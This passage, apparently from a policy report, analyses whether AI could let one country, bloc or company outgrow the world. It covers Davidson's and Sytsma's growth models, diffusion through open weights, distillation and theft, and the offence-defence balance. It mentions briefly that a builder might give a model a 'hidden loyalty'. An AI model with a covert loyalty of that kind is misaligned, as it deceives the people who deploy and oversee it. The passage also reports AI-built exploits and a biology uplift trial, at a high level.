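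Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks two groups are likely to make that effort. The first is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The second is a small group that has taken over the leading country in a coup and can use obedient AI systems to control what the country's companies sell.

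The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion of the essay. He thinks a leader could outgrow the others without doing much to block copying, because people copy at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Spies would also find it harder to steal the leader's secrets, since only AI systems might have access to them. Kokotajlo believes even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

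Davidson replied that followers would also have AI, perhaps rented from the leader's own companies, and could use it to copy the leader faster. He granted that copying might be too slow if followers were six months behind during an intelligence explosion. But he expects improvements in AI software to reach limits eventually, after which followers would get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build its robots and factories, followers would have time to catch up. So the two disagree largely about how quickly physical industry could expand. Kokotajlo's small-country scenario is possible only if factories can multiply within months, which no industry has come close to doing.

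### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials. Davidson also counts patents and the high seas as unclaimed resources, but space is by far the largest.

Whether this would help one country overtake the others depends on how they divided the resources. A country with 60 percent of world output might get 60 percent of the solar system, which would leave its share unchanged. Its share would grow if it arrived first and could keep everyone else out. Davidson leaves this open, and notes that other countries would have good reason to object if they saw that the leader would soon be able to dominate them.

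He is more confident that resources in space could make a lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90 percent of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others learn the same methods, and its lead disappears. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the others will have only a ninth as much to work with, even with the same technology. The argument rests entirely on reasoning about distant technology. If it is right, though, weaker countries would need to negotiate about space before the leader could get there, while it still had something to gain from their agreement.

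### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single AI company could outgrow everyone else. It would first have to become the only supplier of the most advanced AI. It might get ahead by automating its own research, then stay ahead by buying most of the world's AI chips or persuading the government to protect it. The company would then control nearly all the world's mental work, but mental work produces little without machines, buildings and vehicles.

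The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital, far too much for any company to buy. The company would have to start with a smaller amount that could copy itself. Davidson supposes it has $1 trillion of robots and factories, and that its competitors need nine months to develop AI as good as its own. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time, more than the rest of the world had at the start.

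The outcome depends on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about a year just after AGI, and at that rate $1 trillion would become less than $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that he had started counting too early. The company's AI would keep improving throughout an intelligence explosion, so its robots might multiply much faster by the end of it than when the company first built AGI. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still thought it would probably not happen. Kokotajlo thought one company might well succeed.

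Companies have one advantage over countries in keeping an early lead, because a chief executive can refuse sales that would help competitors, while a government has to restrain many firms that all want to make them. But the company would need its own government not to intervene as it acquired more industrial capacity than any state. Governments have strong security reasons to intervene long before that, and they can tax or seize factories on their own territory.

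### RAND's model of two competing blocs

Davidson's equation treats an economy as one quantity that makes itself grow. The RAND economist Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, separates a lead into several parts and asks how each affects the others. He compares a leader and a follower, either of which could be a single country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is
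- z, the deployment gap: how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI
- h, the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy

Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means neither side is ahead, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. He assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and does what its operators want.

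The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which all three gaps receive an extra push. Once that push has faded, they change as follows:

- change in x = λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The letter y stands for the gap in income per person, which the other gaps produce. Each λ (lambda) is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if left alone. A negative value means that the gap shrinks, because the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, a gap would halve in about five years. A positive λx, which Sytsma uses to represent an intelligence explosion, means that the technology gap grows faster as it gets larger.

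The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect one another. β sets how much learning from AI use improves the leader's technology, and ρ sets the rate at which better technology encourages wider use. τ holds the leader back if it tries to use more AI than its hardware can run. μ describes how far higher income pays for more hardware.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only if two conditions hold:

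λx + λz < 0  and  λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition is that the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, shrink when left alone. The second is that this shrinkage is stronger than the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. Two of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios give opposite results.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
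| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| λx + λz | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| λx·λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| β·ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | The lead fades | The lead grows |

In the scaling wall scenario, bigger models stop bringing much improvement, the leader gains little from experience, and the follower catches up. In the development flywheel scenario, the follower copies almost as quickly, and copying alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years. But the leader learns so much from using its AI that both gaps, measured in logarithms, eventually double about once a year. Copying therefore does not guarantee that a follower will catch up, even without an intelligence explosion.

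Sytsma finds that a shortage of hardware slows the leader by limiting how much AI it can use, but can also protect its lead, because the richer side can afford to build more data centres. When hardware is scarce and investment is quick, the lead grows whenever β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). In the development flywheel scenario, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so β·μ is 0.09 and λx·(λh + μ) is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gaps take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

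### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He based some ranges on evidence. For hardware, he used how long companies take to build data centres and chip factories (2.5 to 6.5 years for a factory). For β and ρ, he used the full range from 0 to 1, because there is no precedent for how much AGI would learn from being used.

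The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. After 20 years, the leader was at least a hundred times as rich per person as the follower in anywhere from 39 percent of runs (with a three-month head start and slow investment) to 62 percent (with a two-year head start and fast investment). Starting from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. With a gap that large, the leader might spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

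In the remaining runs the lead kept growing, but slowly. After 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. The United States is already much further ahead of many countries than that, so such a lead may be permanent without being dangerous to anyone.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader got there mainly by spending its extra income on hardware, and in the other 2 it got there through the development flywheel alone. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma reports that the typical run with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years to reach that gap, and the fastest took three. Without one, the typical time was about 14.5 years.

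These shares reflect the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive. He also assumed that λz is always negative, so a positive λx makes their product negative and the run fails the second condition. More than 60 percent of the runs were therefore certain to diverge before the simulation began. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

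The upper end of that range rests on several guesses. Sytsma takes an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumes that automated research would make progress four times as fast. He supposes that half of that progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by others. This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the result would be about 0.2.

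Separating the runs by whether they had an intelligence explosion is more informative. Nearly four in five of the roughly 2,500 runs with one reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 without one. Both figures still depend on the ranges for the other terms, but the difference between them is so large that whether AI progress will feed on itself matters more to this outcome than anything else in the model.

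### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make late in the contest. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, returned to the point when the leader was five times as rich, and changed the terms from there. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, combines limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its construction of data centres. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy.

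| Response and strength | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Sytsma says the effects differ because containment and most parts of denial act on deployment and hardware, while an intelligence explosion directly widens the technology gap.

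The size of the measures he chose also explains much of it. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx was 0.30, it falls to 0.24, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. A follower that could interfere much more heavily with the leader's research would do better, though the model can't show how. The percentages for runs without an intelligence explosion are also imprecise, because they come from only about 80 runs and each run changes them by more than a point.

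Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, in which strong denial averted the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because in those strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

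To deny the leader anything once it is five times as rich, a follower would also have to control chips, materials or equipment that the leader could not replace, or have the help of countries that did. The model has only two blocs, with no explicit trade between them and no alliances, so it leaves out most of the ways a third country could help or hinder either side. It also measures income per person, so a very small country could become a hundred times as rich as a huge one by this measure and still produce less in total.

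Sytsma also holds every term constant over the 20 years. In reality, followers might copy faster as the gap widened, because they would have more to gain. He notes that this would make divergence less common and could turn an endlessly growing lead into a very large but limited one. A lead in income also would not by itself let the leader coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

### Economies of scale without human workers

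Davidson's strategy requires a country to act as one, and AGI might make that much easier. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, observes that many industries favour very large companies, which can spread their fixed costs over more sales and whose divisions can supply one another at cost. The difficulty of coordinating more people usually stops companies from growing indefinitely. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might disagree or mislead one another, while a hundred form 4,950. Companies spend heavily on monitoring staff, but managers still pursue their own careers at the company's expense.

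If every worker were a copy of an AGI that shared the chief executive's aims, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Dai thinks companies could then grow far larger than they are now, and sees no efficiency reason why a single AGI should not run the whole economy. Some governments might notice this and nationalise everything under one AGI that obeyed the ruler or a small group. They could then outcompete countries that refused to do the same. Such a state could also easily keep its technology from spreading, because no private companies would be competing to sell it abroad.

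Rose Hadshar, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, discusses the claim in the comments on her *New 80k problem profile* (2025), a post introducing an article on extreme concentrations of power. She is unsure the claim is right. Removing one limit on size may only expose others. An economy run by copies of one system might invent less, and a single flaw could affect all of it at once. A variety of specialised systems might perform better. Dai himself raised a discouraging precedent when others questioned his argument: many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, also on theoretical grounds.

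Hadshar argues that even if AGI greatly increases economies of scale, this would make one country dominant only if its AI were also much better than everyone else's. If many countries had similar systems, they could all reorganise in the same way, and none would gain on the others. Her argument assumes that they would all be willing to reorganise. A democracy might refuse to put its whole economy under one system, and could then fall behind a dictatorship whose AI was no better.

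## How AI capability spreads to those who did not build it

If Hadshar is right, one country can dominate only while its AI stays much better than everyone else's. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who did not invent it, tends to narrow that lead. Researchers can measure diffusion in today's market, so the evidence on it is firmer than the evidence on growth after AGI. But the evidence on diffusion comes from models far weaker than superintelligence, made by companies that want customers.

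*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses "frontier premium" to mean the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. A country that cannot get the best system loses little if the premium is small, but if it is large, whoever controls that system can deny others something they badly need.

### Downloading, copying and buying

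An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A ministry can keep such a model on its own machines and adapt it without sending data to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a release is permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. Governments and companies can therefore stop only future models from spreading this way.

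Companies change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1. Chinese companies led in open models for most of 2026, but the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released some in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The French company Mistral followed in November. Because companies in several countries release open models, a ban in one country would not stop developers in the others.

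Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice usually called distillation. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers, so the only access they need is a customer account. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

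Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on a graduate-level science test. A distilled model with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. Followers still need large-scale training by trial and error to produce strong reasoning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company with a tenth of the leader's compute make up much, but not all, of its disadvantage.

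The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation in September 2026. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Developers can make their own models harder to distill by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the models' reasoning steps. They could stop distillation almost completely by selling only to trusted customers, but they would lose a lot of revenue.

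Followers can reuse the leader's methods as well as its answers. Methods spread when researchers publish papers, gossip and change jobs, and rivals who hear that something works know where to put their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Even a follower that learned a method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Secrecy could limit this spread, and so could automated research, because fewer people would know the methods.

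A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the leader's system immediately, without training it. Measurements of public models cannot detect this, since a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Stronger security is the obvious defence. The stolen system also might not obey the thief, because its builder might have given it a hidden loyalty. If it obeyed nobody, stealing it would give the thief no power.

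Most people get AI by paying for it, and a foreign customer can rent the newest model without delay as long as the supplier keeps selling. Competition also lowers the price. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that an average task cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower and cost $1.04, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored three points lower and cost $0.94. AISI found a larger difference on cyber tasks that two models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

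Sale is also the easiest channel to close. A government can forbid it, as the US government briefly did for some models in June 2026. Suppliers can merge and raise prices, or keep their best systems for themselves. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a possible future in which several channels narrow at once because laboratories block distillation and guard their methods while the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government would then have the means and the motive to ration access.

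### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version for cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses another combined index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own measure, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result.

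| Date | Source | Model and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open models, general | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, general | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models since January, general | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
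| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model, general | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open model, general | 177 days |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and it did not claim that open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later results justify that caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models in cyber ability, although it was close to the best on general tests.

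Part of the disagreement in the table comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day until December 3 because no better open model appeared. New models can also quickly overtake an old one, as when Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind the leader on the company's index in April. The company then rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of the questions, and the gap on the new version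 was 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Points on the two versions are not comparable, and the closed models had also improved, so the rebuilt test explains only part of the change.

A model with a good score is not necessarily useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, open models became more useful between early 2025 and late 2026, which a steady lag of three or four months does not show. However, laboratories may reach a given score with private models long before they release anything, which would make the true lag longer than any of these figures.

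American policy is meant to lengthen China's lag in AI. Tom's Hardware reported in November that tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, together with defences against distillation, might increase it to nine months. Raschka's later figure of about three months shows no such increase yet, though Moonshot may have trained its model before the measures took effect. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the pressure to close the channels through which AI capability spreads will continue however far behind the followers are.

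### A constant lag and a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how much better the leader's system is, because that depends on how much the leader improves during the lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), yaroslavvb calculated that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time already scored 60.

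Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and the follower always has what the leader had L months ago. After t months the leader has reached C·2^(t/D), where C is its starting level, and the follower has reached C·2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = 2^(L/D)

| Doubling time (D) | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.5 |
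| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

If progress speeds up, a follower can fall far behind in capability even if its lag in time doesn't grow. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time fell to one month, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month to keep the same ratio. AI could help it copy faster, but some delays might remain. If a training run still took three months, that delay alone would leave the follower with an eighth of the leader's capability.

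Capability has no agreed unit, so the formula is an illustration of a mechanism, not a prediction. If we measure capability by the work a system does per chip, and use Sytsma's six-month doubling time for AI software, a four-month lag means the leader's system does 1.6 times as much work per chip as the follower's. With his fourfold speed-up from automated research, the ratio would be about 6.

How much a given ratio matters depends on the task. A tax office that uses AI to find arithmetic errors gains nothing from a better model once its current one finds them all. Other tasks have thresholds. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, short of taking over the network. In a direct contest, such as a war or an auction, a small advantage may decide the result even when both sides have excellent systems.

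The formula also assumes that doubling continues. If AI software eventually approaches a limit, as Davidson expects, the follower will catch up and the ratio will fall back towards 1. A brief, very large lead would then do lasting harm to the follower only if the leader used it to gain something the follower could not later copy, such as control of territory or of resources in space.

### Who gains from AI that everyone can buy

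Followers might do well even if they never catch up. In Davidson's example, American AI systems needed German machines and workers to build robots. Economists call these complementary inputs. Other examples are expert knowledge, land, trusted brands and good relationships with suppliers. Forethought has published an argument that the owners of these inputs could receive much of the gain from AI. Its premises are that AI companies keep only a small part of the value their systems create, as the producers of widely useful technologies often do, and that most of the complementary inputs are outside the United States. If both are true, a large share of the gain goes to people in other countries.

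The first premise depends on competition between AI suppliers. Suppose AI would let a German machine maker produce an extra $100 million worth of goods a year. If several suppliers offer equally good systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running a system, say $5 million, and the manufacturer keeps about $95 million. A sole supplier could charge nearly the whole $100 million.

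Open-weight models limit what a monopolist can charge. If the monopolist's model would add $100 million for the manufacturer, and a free model that also costs $5 million to run would add $80 million, the manufacturer can make $75 million without the monopolist and will not pay it more than $25 million. Free models therefore limit prices even for customers who never use them. But if the frontier premium grew until the free model added only $10 million, the monopolist could charge up to $95 million. The lag in the previous tables affects how the gains are divided as well as who has the best system.

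Robots could make the second premise false. The German manufacturer has a strong position only while its factory and workers are hard to replace. If AI-designed robots could build an equally good factory in Texas within a year, the manufacturer would have to accept a price low enough to make building the new factory not worthwhile. Mineral deposits and land would keep their value longer, because nobody can manufacture them cheaply. Some expert knowledge might lose its value sooner, since AI systems could learn it from the companies that used them.

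AI companies could also buy the inputs. If an American company bought a German factory, Germany could still tax and regulate it, but the after-tax profit would go abroad. A company could not afford most of the world's physical capital, but it might need to buy only the few things that everyone else depended on. Governments can block such purchases, though a government that needed the buyer's AI might hesitate.

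The argument is most hopeful for countries with a lot of industry, such as Germany and Japan. Countries that mainly export office services or cheap labour own less that AI would make more valuable, and AI could replace more of what they sell. Even for the richer countries, Forethought presents the argument as a hope, and the same essay predicts that by default the United States would become economically dominant and leave middle powers far behind.

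### A model and the compute to run it

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same parameters, but how much work they can do with it depends on how many chips they have. Suppose one copy that can do an engineer's job needs ten chips. A country with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, while a country with a thousand chips can run 100, and sharing the model does not narrow that gap.

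Differences in compute and in software multiply. By Segal's count, the United States had about five times as much computing-cluster performance as China, so with identical models it could do about five times as much AI work. If Chinese models were four months behind and efficiency doubled every four months, they would do half as much work per chip, and the United States could do about ten times as much work in total.

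Some uses of AI need very few copies of a system. One copy can advise a president or diagnose a patient, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less. A small actor can therefore expect good advice, and some ability to do damage, from hardware it can afford.

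Using AI to run a tax service, protect every hospital network or replace a workforce takes a lot of computing power. So does AI research, because laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. A group that stole the world's best model but had few chips could not improve it as fast as its builder could, so the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

Compute is easier to withhold than a model, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, allegedly delayed its releases after the US government tightened its rules on renting out data centres in Asia. Those rules could not recall the GLM models that people had already downloaded.

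A customer who rents a model also gets to use the supplier's chips. A country with almost no data centres could therefore use thousands of AI systems as engineers, until the supplier or its government cut off access. If the country had also downloaded an open-weight model, it could keep using that, but the model would be older and weaker, and the country could run only as many copies as its own chips could support.

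## Attack, defence and deterrence by weaker actors

A small group with a downloaded model and a few chips may soon be able to do serious damage. That ability could give the group power over much stronger actors, or frighten those actors into controlling everyone more tightly. The evidence comes from simple mathematical models, Cold War history, colonial wars, a laboratory trial and a few cyber tests. Only the trial and the cyber tests measured anything AI has done.

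### When more effort helps the attacker

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. A common measure is the ratio of what the attacker has to spend to what the defender has to spend. If an attacker needs $3 million of weapons to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. The balance applies to a particular kind of attack between particular actors, so a country may be easy to hack but hard to invade.

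Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance can change direction when both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. One of their examples is the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not already found and fixed it. Suppose a system has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. An attacker who spends effort A against a defender who spends D can then expect

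usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table assumes ten flaws.

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 |

When attacker and defender both do little searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker almost none to use. A border wall works similarly, because an invader can go around half a wall but not a complete one. AI that searches for flaws could therefore make attacks easier at first and much harder later.

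Cheap AI would help a small attacker most against organisations that do not use it to defend themselves, such as a hospital that spends 2 units of effort against the attacker's 8. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw becomes useless once the defender has found it. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code, and users take time to install fixes. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes, and these would work against anyone who had not yet updated.

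In some kinds of conflict, defence may never catch up with attack. If an attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through, because every interceptor has some chance of missing. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could launch enough interceptors to stop everything, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

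War deaths show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which some people take as a sign that the balance between attack and defence rarely shifts. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths do not measure this balance. Few people might die because attacking is hard, or because it is so easy that everyone is afraid to start a war.

### Easy destruction and central control

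In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies become far better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

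Bostrom argues that among billions of people, a few would destroy a city if they could, out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful of attackers could be enough to cause the destruction. If every home contained the ingredients for such a weapon, governments could not ban them and would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.

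Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this surveillance would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Every country would have to take part, because a single attacker in a country that refused might kill billions of people elsewhere. Some authority would therefore need the power to compel states to take part, and Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory do this.

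If Bostrom is right, spreading the power to destroy would concentrate political power. Millions of people would become able to kill on a huge scale, and whoever ran the surveillance needed to stop them would gain control over all of them, including those who never wanted to hurt anyone. That surveillance would also be very useful to a leader planning a coup. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect tyrants, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether the remedy would be worth its dangers. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

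Total surveillance is necessary only if nothing narrower would work. If a dangerous technology depends on a scarce input, governments can guard that input and leave most people alone. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly proposes tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the parameters of the best models and encouraging companies to detect misuse.

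Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. This would shift power towards large states, because the countries that control AI chips would in practice decide which small states were pariahs.

### How much AI helps a beginner

These remedies would be premature if mass destruction remained difficult. Governments and AI companies consider biology one of the most worrying fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in this field. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also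 use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI may instead have made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

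So few participants completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like this would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three. The participants also had only four hours of training in using the models, which are now old. A real group might include a trained biologist, but it would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the organisers did for the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

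The trial suggests that in 2025 good written advice could not replace practical skill. Capable laboratory robots could remove the need for that skill. Cyberattacks require no manual skill, yet the open model in AISI's simulated attack failed to take over the network. Neither result shows how much harm a group with superintelligent help could do.

### When a threat gives leverage

Suppose a group really could cause great harm. It would gain leverage only if its target did better by giving in than by refusing. Let p be the chance of an attack if the target refuses, q the chance if it gives in, L the loss from an attack and C the cost of meeting the demand. Giving in makes sense only if

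(p − q) × L > C

A group that could do $10 billion of damage, and would attack if and only if the target refused to pay, could demand almost $10 billion. But if the target expects a 50 percent chance of attack after refusing and a 40 percent chance after paying, it should pay no more than $1 billion. The group's leverage therefore depends on the target believing both that it would attack if refused and that it would hold back if paid. The target might also be able to destroy the group first, if that cost less than the demand.

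A nuclear second-strike force, one that can survive an enemy's attack and retaliate, meets these conditions best. According to Bostrom, many strategists believe that the superpowers' relationship became more stable once both had such forces, especially on submarines, in the 1960s. Before then, American plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. A state facing conquest has little left to lose, so its threat to retaliate is believable, and it has no reason to use its weapons if nobody attacks.

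A nuclear threat that deters invasion is nearly useless for other demands. If a small nuclear power threatened to start a war unless an AI company shared its profits, few people would believe it, because carrying out the threat would lead to that country's own destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear" kind of dominance, in which one state uses AI to overpower its rivals with cyberattacks or drones without disabling their nuclear forces. A small nuclear power might therefore be safe from invasion but have little say in anything else.

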